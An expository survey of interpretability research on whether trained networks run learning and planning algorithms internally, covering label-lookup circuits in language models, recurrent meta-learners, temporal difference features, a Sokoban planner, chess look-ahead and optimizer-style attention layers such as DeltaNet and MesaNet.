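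Replacing a sentence with another of the same class hardly affected the answer, so the slot's key encodes the class rather than the exact wording.

At the final arrow, the model computes the class of the new sentence. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 account for 40% of the effect of replacing that sentence with one from the other class. They write a different direction from the one stored in the slots, but it is suited to the heads that compare the two directions.

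**Reading the slots.** About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with the keys and copy the labels that match. In this example, they attend most to the slots after complaints and retrieve "bar". They work like induction heads that match on the class of a sentence instead of an exact token. If $n$ of the $N$ slots match, the share of a reader's attention that goes to them is

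$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + r + e^{S}}$$

where $L$ is the attention score of a matching slot relative to a non-matching one, and $S$ is the score of the first token in the prompt. The constant $r$ covers all other positions.

A head's softmax attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to read puts most of its attention on the first token, which is called an attention sink. Suppose that two of four slots match, with $L = 2$, $S = 5$ and $r = 0$. The matching slots get only 9% of the attention. If $S$ falls to 2, they get 61%.

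The model lowers $S$ when a label occurs more than once in the prompt. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect repeated labels, and heads in layers 20 to 23 combine their signals at the final arrow. On one prompt that Gao and Gao traced through every layer, the signal rose from 2.5 at layer 18 to 12.3 at layer 23. Artificially adding the signal lowered the sink's score, relative to the matching slots, by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers. Removing the sixteen detectors eliminated only about half of the signal's normal difference between prompts with and without repeated labels, and the source of the other half is unknown.

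**Suppressing the latest label.** The readers favor recent slots, so on their own they would tend to repeat the latest label. Two dozen heads, which the researchers call brakes, counteract this by lowering that label's probability. Removing them nearly tripled the average margin but biased the model towards the latest label. Heads in the last six layers then turn much of what the readers collected into the final prediction.

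The researchers also found why a model might acquire a gate. They trained small transformers on a synthetic version of the task, and no gate formed when looking up a label was always correct. When they made lookup useless on prompts without repeated labels, a gate formed in all four runs that learned the task.

### How much the circuit explains

To measure how much of an example's effect passes through the readers, Gao and Gao changed the class of an example sentence and copied only the outputs of twenty readers into the model's run on the original prompt. In Qwen, this reproduced 60% of the full effect on the margin when the labels were rare words and 57% when they were simpler labels like "foo". In Llama, it reproduced 45% and 54%, respectively. In SmolLM3, it reproduced slightly more than the full effect, so other parts of that model must have the opposite effect.

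They also kept only the heads they had identified and replaced the outputs of all others at the final arrow with values from similar prompts. A set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of Qwen's margin. A further search produced a set of 189 heads, about a sixth of the model's total. With this set, the margin on simple labels was 0.89 nats higher than the original 0.55, because many of the excluded heads normally reduce the margin.

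The set is clearly sufficient to retrieve the right label, but it makes the model much more confident, so it does not reproduce the model's behaviour exactly. The test also left the rest of the prompt untouched, so it covers only how the model reads the slots, not how it fills them. The result also depends on the replacement values, since the identified heads did no better than a random set when the researchers used averages from ordinary text.

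Many of the heads matter little individually. Removing any single reader from Qwen lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats, whereas removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74. This is partly because no head directly adds more than about 0.2 nats to the answer, so a large margin requires many of them. The heads also seem to carry different information. Amplifying three of the twenty readers after removing the other seventeen recovered only part of the loss, so the removed heads must have supplied information that the remaining three lacked.

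### Other sizes and failed predictions

Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all had the same kinds of parts. The researchers searched each model separately, so the sizes share an overall design rather than a fixed list of heads. For the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model, they reused the 189 heads from the original. With ordinary words as labels, those heads kept 79% of the part of the margin that followed the examples.

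The comparison across sizes helps to explain an earlier finding. Wei and co-workers reported in 2023 that when two meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", are swapped, only large models follow the examples instead of the words' usual meanings. Gao and Gao measured the margin with normal labels and with swapped ones. Half the sum of the two margins gives the influence of the examples, and half the difference gives that of the words' meanings.

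| Parameters | Influence of examples (nats) | Influence of word meaning (nats) | Margin with swapped labels (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

Both influences grow with model size, but the influence of the examples grows faster. An ability that seems to appear only in large models can therefore come from a change in the relative strength of parts that small models already have.

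Several predictions failed. The formula for the readers' attention, fitted on prompts with twelve examples, made correct predictions for fewer matching slots. But with eighteen examples, its median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, about twice the 0.07 limit the researchers had set in advance. Each head gave a nearly fixed total share of its attention to the matching slots, so additional examples only divided that share further. The formula has no term for this cap on total attention, and the researchers can't yet explain it.

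They had also expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, but it left them unchanged and made the readers about three times as important. They predicted that the brakes' combined effect would grow steadily with model size, but it fell between 4 and 8 billion parameters. In SmolLM3 and Llama, removing the heads that detect repeated labels changed the gate signal in the predicted direction but did not have the expected effect on the answer. The full path from repeated labels to behaviour is therefore established only in Qwen.

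### A learning algorithm, but hardly an optimizer

The lookup is a learning algorithm in the ordinary sense. Qwen retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class and 96% with six. It can also apply an arbitrary pairing of labels and classes that it has never seen. Among textbook algorithms, the lookup most resembles a nearest-neighbour method, which stores its training examples and labels a new input using the labels of the most similar ones.

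The circuit is not a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense, because it doesn't represent an objective or search for an output that scores well on one. The readers compare slots only to find those that match the query. If that counted as search, almost any attention head would qualify. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* raises this problem with the original definition.

It is less clear whether the lookup is an optimizer in the loose sense of a procedure that fits a model to its context. Gao and Gao found "no step that resembles a gradient update". But the work on single attention layers showed that a similarity-weighted vote among the examples can also be described as a single gradient step, so the lookup could arguably be called gradient descent.

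The two descriptions would differ only at a second step, which in the regression construction requires subtracting the current prediction from the stored labels. The slots in these language models hold the identity of the label, and the researchers report no such subtraction. The brakes don't perform it either, since they respond to which label came last, not to whether the model's prediction was wrong. However, a vote among matching examples is enough to sort sentences into two clearly different classes, so the task doesn't require a more elaborate method.

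The categories that the model already represents also limit what the lookup can learn. The models never learned to apply labels based on a word's third letter or on whether its length was odd or even, however many examples they saw. These properties were not linearly readable from the activations at the arrow. When the researchers wrote an artificial class signal into the slots and the query, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. In this setting, the examples teach the model which label goes with each existing category, but not a new way of categorizing.

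Language models may need a method other than looking up labels for long lists of examples, numerical problems and tasks with many classes. Gao and Gao did not study these, or tasks that a user explains in words, so a language model that looks up labels in one prompt could still fit a model by some iterative method in another.

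## Do trained agents run recognizable learning and planning algorithms?

The prompts in the last section contained correct answers for the model to copy, but an agent usually has none. It acts, receives a reward that measures how good the result was, and has to use that reward to decide what to do next.

Learning means using the rewards received so far in an episode to make better choices later in it, as when a gambler tries several slot machines and settles on the one that pays best. Planning means working out where actions would lead before taking them. A chess player who calculates a sequence of moves is planning, and may learn nothing new about chess by doing so. Planning is closer to the strict definition of a mesa-optimizer, which requires a search through possible outputs or plans.

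Recurrent agents trained on simple gambling tasks behave almost exactly like the best possible learner, though there is less evidence that they compute the answer the same way. The most complete account of learned planning is of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers have also found look-ahead in a strong chess network, but its later layers sometimes override the solution.

### Recurrent agents and the best possible learner

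In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained LSTM networks on 14 kinds of task. In ten of them the network predicted the next observation, such as the result of a coin toss, and in the other four it chose repeatedly between two slot machines. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had its own hidden setting, such as the coin's bias. The weights stayed fixed during an episode, as in other in-context learning.

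The researchers chose these tasks because the best possible strategy is known. If a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best estimate of the chance of heads after $h$ heads and $t$ tails is

$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

After heads, tails, heads, the estimated probability of heads is 3/5. An optimal predictor needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails. For slot machines that either pay out or don't, an optimal agent needs the number of successes and failures on each machine. It turns these into a score for each machine called the Gittins index, which combines the expected payout with the value of learning more about the machine. Agents that use their experience this way are called Bayes-optimal.

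The trained networks' predictions were nearly identical to the optimal ones, and on the slot machines the networks earned about as much as an optimal player. This was expected in theory, because an agent that fully optimizes its average performance over many tasks must be Bayes-optimal. The match shows that training succeeded, but it doesn't show whether the networks keep counts.

Mikulik and colleagues compared the agents' internal computations using the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if there is a map from the second machine's states to the first's that preserves the outputs and the way states change. They gave the LSTM and the optimal agent the same inputs and recorded the states of both. They reduced the LSTM's state to its main directions of variation, keeping as many as there are numbers in the optimal agent's state. Then they trained a small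 network to translate one agent's states into the other's, and compared the outputs that the original and translated states produced.

Translating LSTM states into optimal ones produced states and outputs that matched closely. In the opposite direction, the outputs sometimes differed noticeably. The researchers suspect that the LSTM remembers more than it needs. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they lead to the same state in the optimal agent. They may lead to different states in the LSTM, in which case no map can send the single optimal state to both.

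The close match in the first direction is weaker evidence than it seems. Untrained networks often scored about as well on the similarity of states. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different state for every history, and a flexible translator can compute the counts from that state. Once the translator has recovered the counts, the outputs will match for any network that behaves optimally. The opposite direction is a more demanding test because the LSTM's own output layer has to compute outputs from the translated state, and the match was less reliable there.

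Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that such an agent's memory holds a belief about which task it is facing. In one of their two test environments, the agent had ten pulls on two levers, only one of which paid out. They compared an ordinary recurrent agent with one whose memory they erased after every pull. From the second pull on, they told this second agent which task it was facing. Both agents learned to guess once and then always pull the right lever, averaging a reward of 9.5. The result fits the proposal, but any successful agent would behave this way in so simple a task. If right, the proposal would explain why a recurrent agent trained only to make a simulated robot walk forward could not make it walk backward, since walking backward was not among the tasks it had learned to recognize.

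### The temporal difference error

Counting works when each action brings its reward at once. When rewards arrive later, the agent also has to work out which earlier steps deserve the credit. The standard solution is temporal difference learning, which keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the future reward to expect from each state $s$. After the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, it computes

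$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\delta$ is the temporal difference error, which is positive when things turn out better than expected.

Suppose the agent values state A at 2 and state B at 5, and moves from A to B with a reward of 0. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 2 = 2.5$, so the agent raises its value for A to 2.25 before it has received any reward. Q-learning, a common variant, updates the value of each action in each state in the same way.

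A transformer layer can carry out this update. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, give explicit weights for a single layer of linear attention. Each past step takes up one column of the prompt, which holds the features $x$ of the state, the discounted features $\gamma x'$ of the next state, and the reward. A final column holds the number 1 and a weight vector $w$, so that the estimated value of a state is $w^\top x$. The layer compares the final column with each past step, and the attention score comes out as

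$$r + \gamma\, w^\top x' - w^\top x$$

which is the temporal difference error. The head multiplies this score by $\alpha x$, averages over all past steps and adds the result to $w$.

In the example, if A has the features (1, 0) and B has the features (0, 1), then $w$ is (2, 5). The attention score is 2.5. The layer adds $0.1 \times 2.5 \times (1, 0)$ to $w$, which gives (2.25, 5), the same as before.

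The model then appends the new $w$ to the prompt and runs again, so each further reasoning step, written as a weight vector rather than a sentence, performs one more update. The error provably shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor that depends on how much experience the prompt contains.

*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends earlier results on linear attention to softmax attention. In its construction, each layer performs one update, and the softmax spreads each error over states similar to the one where it occurred. The proof that the estimates converge requires this spreading to be slight. With a discount factor of 0.9, each state must give more than 95% of its attention to its own past occurrences.

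Both papers also prove that the hand-built weights minimize a particular pretraining loss. Like the constructions for regression, these results don't show that a model trained on ordinary text does anything similar.

### Temporal difference errors in a language model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for temporal difference errors in the language model Llama 3 70B. Its residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token, and a single number often mixes several concepts. They therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a limited number of active features, which tend to be easier to interpret. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of the model's 80 blocks on each of three tasks.

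In the first task, the model chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again to receive a reward. Each run had 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven. The model did much better than chance and often found the best strategy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. Q-learning predicted the larger model's choices better than a rule that considers only immediate rewards, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 against 2,864 (lower is better). A rule that repeats frequent actions scored 5,745, worse than guessing.

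The second task tested whether the model could follow another agent's learning. The model received the moves and rewards of Q-learning agents finding their way across a 5-by-5 grid, and had to predict their next moves. It predicted the same moves less well when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones, so its predictions relied on the rewards as well as the pattern of earlier moves.

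The third task had no rewards. The model read a random walk through a network of 15 named points, arranged in three groups of five, and predicted the next point. Temporal difference learning can also estimate how often each point will come up in the near future, which is called the successor representation. This estimate reflects the overall layout of the network, whereas counting transitions shows only which points are neighbours.

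In each task, the researchers searched for features that rose and fell with the temporal difference errors of a suitable learning algorithm. They then set those features to zero while the model performed the task.

| Task | Correlation with the error | Effect of setting the features to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Two choices | 0.58 (one feature) | Lower rewards, and choices less like Q-learning |
| Grid | At least 0.75 (four features) | Clearly worse predictions |
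| Network of points | 0.60 (one feature) | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

The last effect is larger than it looks, because each point has about four neighbours and no method could predict the next one much more than a quarter of the time. As a control in the grid task, removing the features least correlated with the error hardly changed the predictions. In the first task, setting the feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the traces of action values and errors in later blocks.

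The interventions are good evidence that the model uses these features, but it is less clear that the features represent temporal difference errors. The feature with a correlation of 0.58 shares about a third of its variation with the error, and it was the best match among all the features in 80 blocks. Temporal difference errors are also related to simpler quantities, such as reward or general surprise. The best evidence against surprise comes from the third task, where a measure of surprise based on transition counts had a correlation of at most 0.18 with any feature, compared with 0.60 for the temporal difference error.

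Setting a feature to zero also doesn't test the algorithm's defining step, which is changing a stored value in proportion to the error. A more specific test would be to raise the feature after a particular action and check whether the model then prefers that action. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no circuit-level account of how the model computes the errors or updates the values. The evidence is therefore at about the same stage as the evidence from probing regression models, with the important addition of causal tests.

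### How a Sokoban network stores its plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. Good play requires thinking ahead because the player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels with 10-by-10 boards. No one gave it the rules or a planning procedure. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Earlier work had suggested that it plans, because its solve rate rose by 4.7% when it processed the first image ten times before moving, and because probes could predict its later moves from its activations.

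The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid in the shape of the board. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59, which they call path channels, hold parts of a plan. For example, a high value on a square in a "push right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it to the right. The planned route can therefore be read directly from these channels, without training a probe.

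To check these labels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network refill them from the current image. Erasing the 59 path channels this way reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

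They also edited the agent's plan. Changing the box channels made the agent take a different action of their choosing in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using an earlier probe. Changing the channels that represent the agent's own movements worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using the probe. The probes had evidently given some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

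Two boxes sometimes have to pass over the same square in different directions. The network handles this with separate long-term channels, which hold moves roughly 10 to 50 steps away. The second push stays there until the first is complete, and then moves into the short-term channels.

### How the network builds and drops plans

The network builds its plan from both ends. The input weights first mark a few squares next to the boxes and the targets. Sets of 3-by-3 weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, then extend the plan from these squares one square at a time. If "push right" is active on one square, the forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Another kernel extends the route backward from the target. These weights encode where a move leads, so they form part of a model of the game.

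Other kernels let a route turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels are weaker than the straight ones, so routes continue straight until something blocks them. Walls and targets contribute negative values, which stop a route from running past them.

The same kernels also undo bad routes. In one 20-by-20 level, a route growing backward from the target reached a junction, went up, turned right and ran into a wall. The wall produced a strong negative value, which the kernels carried back along the route. As the route weakened, the other direction at the junction became active and led to a solution. When the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

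They repeated this test on 512 levels, in cases where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. The short-term figure may be lower because those channels also compete with one another, which can also produce negative values.

That competition determines which of two possible routes the agent takes. On any given square, each short-term direction suppresses the others, so a slight advantage soon becomes a clear choice. On a level with two equally good routes, one took over within two steps. Removing the connections between the two directions left both routes active.

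This account also explains a failure on larger boards. The network had trained on 10-by-10 levels, and on a 40-by-40 level its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. If each extension keeps 80% of the activation, only 11% is left after ten squares. If the weights were 1.2 times as large, each extension would keep 96%, and 66% would be left after ten squares. At 1.4 times, the activation would grow with every square and soon become too large.

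The real network behaved similarly. Multiplying its recurrent weights by 1.2 let it solve a 40-by-40 version of the level with the junction, which it had previously failed at 30-by-30. On a zigzag level, the largest board it could solve grew from 15-by-15 to 25-by-25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on a 40-by-40 board got stuck in a loop. The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that works, but the detailed results support 1.2. The repair is strong evidence for the account because the weight change was based on the proposed mechanism and let the network solve larger boards than it could before.

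Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points. Most of these networks also showed the competition between directions. However, the researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

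### Does the Sokoban network have an objective?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is conclusive evidence that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. The network fits the strict definition of a mesa-optimizer much better than a regression model does, because it builds possible routes, discards some and selects among the rest. The definition also requires an explicit objective, which they see in the strength of the path activations. Targets raise this strength and obstacles lower it.

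This objective differs slightly from the training reward. The reward favors shorter routes because the agent loses 0.1 points per step, but the activations don't represent route length. The network usually picks the shorter route only because it finishes building that one first. To show this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter one.

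The example is harmless, but researchers can rarely see inside a network how its criterion departs from its reward, as they can here. The criterion may not count as an explicit objective, because the network has no separate component that scores a finished plan. The values that guide the choice are the plan itself, and they depend partly on how recently and directly the kernels reinforced it. Someone who requires a distinct objective would call this network a planner but not quite a mesa-optimizer.

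### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. Researchers have studied the network without the search. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in a single forward pass. Unlike the models in most interpretability experiments, it was built to be as strong as possible.

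In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chess network looks ahead, using 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker version does not. Each puzzle has a single best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one move. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the h4 square should influence its choice of the knight move.

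Using activation patching, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker version, then copied the resulting activations into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the squares of the first move and the altered piece, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

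They also found part of the route this information takes. One attention head in layer 12 often moves information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this one attention weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as the knight. Blocking information from the third move's square in the heads for the right piece had an effect of at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles where the line continued beyond that move.

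Finally, a simple probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The puzzles were chosen because they are difficult and the network solves them, so these results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. The results also cover only a single line of moves, so they don't show that the network searches, which would require comparing several lines.

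*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined both how far ahead a network looks and how it handles alternative lines of play. The fifth move had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle, while the seventh move's effect was barely detectable. The effect depended on which moves landed on the same square, and this dependence was much the same for later and earlier moves. This suggests that the network reuses a general mechanism instead of learning a separate rule for each depth.

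To study alternative lines, Cruz selected 609 positions in which the network gave two first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network compares the two continuations. Cruz concedes that the network may still be recognizing elaborate patterns rather than planning. For this network, researchers have no equivalent of the Sokoban kernels, whose weights show how one planned move leads to the next.

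### Correct solutions that later layers override

Finding an algorithm in a network does not guarantee that the network will act on its result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) removed the contributions of all layers after a given one and applied the usual output step, to see which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped there. In many puzzles, stopping at a middle or late layer gave the winning move, but the full computation did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

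The look-ahead mechanism seemed to work normally in these positions. The square of the third move still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network's estimate of winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

The network may forget correct moves because its late layers favour safer play. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. The researchers also measured how strongly each layer's preferred moves served goals such as protecting the king or creating threats, and found a shift towards safety in late layers. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the final MLP, so much of the change happens in that component.

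To test this explanation, the researchers computed a direction in the activations that makes the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. Adding it at layer 13, near the end of the network, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen the layer and strength using a separate, general set of 10,000 puzzles. On that set, the network recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and solved 519 more puzzles overall, but it also had 129 new failures. Adding random directions instead helped far less.

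The result supports the explanation, but it doesn't prove that the steering only uncovers solutions the network had already found. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward bold play, so making the network play more boldly should help even where there was no earlier solution to uncover.

The training objective does not seem to be the cause. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a search program, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of the weight on average. The late layers also make the network much stronger overall. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without the last layer 1670. A preference for safety is probably right in most games but wrong in these positions.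 Someone who knew only about the look-ahead circuit would have mispredicted the network's move.

### Planning ahead in language models

Language models produce one token at a time, but they sometimes prepare for later ones. The clearest published case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for possible last words, such as "rabbit", were active before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a "green" feature, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

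These interventions go further than evidence from decoding alone because they show that the planned word influences the words before it. In 2023, Pal and colleagues showed that a language model's activations contain some information about later tokens. As Jenner and colleagues point out, however, that work did not focus on whether the model uses this information for its current prediction.

The explanation of the couplet is much less complete than that of the Sokoban network. Taufeeque and colleagues note that such accounts of language models rest on effects measured in particular prompts, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input. The rhyme experiment shows the model working towards an end point, with more than one candidate available. It doesn't show the model building complete lines, comparing them and discarding the worse ones, so the model plans in a weaker sense than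 the Sokoban network does.

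## Which models have an optimizer built into their layers?

Designers built a learning algorithm into certain layers of some newer language models, whereas in the transformers and agents described so far, researchers had to find out whether training had produced one. These layers keep a matrix of temporary weights and update it by a gradient step at every token, so finding a gradient step in them is expected. They now make up most of the attention layers in some of the largest models with public weights.

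### The delta rule

Softmax attention keeps the key and value of every past token, so its memory grows with the length of the text. To avoid this growth, linear attention sums the products $v k^\top$ in a matrix $S$ of fixed size. But it can only add to $S$, so a new value can't replace an old one. If the same key appears twice with different values, a query for that key retrieves the sum of both.

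DeltaNet, a layer that Schlag and co-workers introduced in 2021, corrects the stored value instead. It first computes $Sk$, the value that the matrix currently returns for the new key, and compares it with the new value $v$:

$$L(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v - Sk\|^2, \qquad \nabla L(S) = -(v - Sk)\,k^\top$$

One gradient step with learning rate $\beta$ gives the delta rule:

$$S \leftarrow S + \beta\,(v - Sk)\,k^\top$$

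The layer computes $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. Suppose that the key has length 1 and currently retrieves 2, the new value is 6, and $\beta$ is 0.5:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{error} &= 6 - 2 = 4\\ \text{new stored value} &= 2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4\end{aligned}$$

If the same pair repeats, the stored value rises to 5, then 5.5, and approaches 6. With the same learning rate, linear attention would take the value from 2 to 5, 8 and 11, and it would keep growing.

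Linear attention is also a gradient step, but on the loss $-v^\top S k$, which rewards agreement between the stored and new values and has no minimum. Like the regression studies, *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) derives the same layer as one gradient step from zero on the squared error over all pairs so far. Since two different losses lead to the same computation, the loss is partly a choice of how to describe the layer's update rule.

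Later versions add forgetting. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the old matrix by a number between 0 and 1 at each step. Wang and colleagues show that, apart from a rescaling of the values, this is the delta rule with a penalty on large weights. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has a separate forgetting rate for each dimension of the key. In the form given in *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), with these rates on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, the update is

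$$S \leftarrow SD + \beta\,(v - SDk)\,k^\top$$

The layer first lets the memory decay, then computes the error that remains and corrects part of it.

### Solving the whole problem at every token

The delta rule reduces the error on the latest pair only, and in doing so it can damage earlier ones. The mesa-layer avoids this by finding the matrix that minimizes the squared error over all pairs so far, plus a penalty on large weights. The solution is

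$$S_t = G_t\,(H_t + \Lambda)^{-1}, \qquad G_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top, \qquad H_t = \sum_{i \le t} k_i k_i^\top$$

where $\Lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, suppose the key (1, 0) has the value 1 and a second key, (0.6, 0.8), has the value 0. The keys overlap, so storing one affects the other. The table shows what each layer retrieves after storing both pairs, with a learning rate of 1 and a negligible penalty.

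| Layer | Stored weights | First key (correct: 1) | Second key (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| DeltaNet | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Mesa-layer | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues introduced the mesa-layer, the purpose-built layer that did best on their synthetic sequences. They updated the inverse matrix from one token to the next using a classical method called recursive least squares. This takes little compute when a model generates text, but it slows training because the updates cannot run in parallel across tokens. It also becomes numerically unstable with forgetting.

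A later version by von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, removes both problems. The layer stores $G$ and $H$, to which it can apply a forgetting factor like any other linear attention layer. For each query $q$, it then solves

$$(H_t + \Lambda)\,q^* = q$$

by the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative way of solving linear equations, and outputs $G_t q^*$. Each iteration has the form of linear attention, so the researchers could reuse fast parallel code. With zero iterations, $q^*$ equals $q$ and the layer is ordinary linear attention with forgetting. This is the same order of operations as in Proposition 2, the construction in which several attention layers refine the query before a single gradient step. In trained transformers, researchers had to look for traces of it with probes, whereas in MesaNet it is written into the code.

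The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text. Apart from their individually tuned learning rates, the models differed only in the layer that combines information across tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other two columns show accuracy.

| Model | Average perplexity | Recall from the context | Word unscrambling, 100 examples |
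|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 14.05 | 40.5% | 7.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.87 | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| MesaNet | 13.79 | 41.8% | 10.1% |
| Transformer | About the same as MesaNet | 52.3% | 7.0% |

Solving the problem fully gave a small but fairly consistent advantage over a single gradient step. The much larger gap in recall between MesaNet and the transformer probably comes from memory size. The keys had 128 dimensions, so a linear map can store at most 128 unrelated key-value pairs exactly, however well the layer fits it, while the transformer keeps all 2,048 tokens. MesaNet predicted tokens early in the text better than the transformer did, but fell behind on later ones.

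With 30 iterations, a mesa-layer needs roughly 30 times as many operations as linear attention, although its training speed on current hardware remained competitive. When the researchers let each head stop once its answer was accurate enough, the average fell to about nine iterations with no loss in performance. Only one or two heads in each layer had problems that became harder to solve as the text got longer. The researchers still consider the extra computation during inference MesaNet's biggest shortcoming.

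### Loss, step and memory

Wang and colleagues describe all these layers as test-time regression. Each layer fits a function from keys to values as it processes its input, then applies that function to the query. A designer chooses how much weight each key-value pair gets, what kind of function to fit, and how to fit it.

| Layer | Loss | How the layer reduces it | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Squared error over all pairs | One gradient step from zero | One matrix |
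| DeltaNet | Squared error on the latest pair | One gradient step from the previous matrix | One matrix |
| Gated DeltaNet | The same, plus a penalty on large weights | One gradient step from the previous matrix | One matrix |
| Mesa-layer | Squared error over all pairs, plus a penalty | Solves the problem almost exactly | Two matrices |
| Softmax attention | Squared error, weighted by similarity to the query | Solves the problem exactly | Every past key and value |

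The last row holds because a weighted average is the constant $c$ that minimizes a weighted squared error:

$$\arg\min_c \sum_i s_i\,\|v_i - c\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i s_i v_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

With $s_i = e^{k_i^\top q}$, up to scaling, this is softmax attention. (For the weights to depend only on distance, as the statistical method requires, the keys and queries must all have the same length.)

On this reading, every transformer since 2017 has had an optimizer in every attention layer. The mathematics is correct, but attention only takes an average, with no error signal or correction, so calling it an optimizer adds little. DeltaNet and the mesa-layer are substantively different, because DeltaNet computes an error and corrects for it, and the mesa-layer runs an explicit solver.

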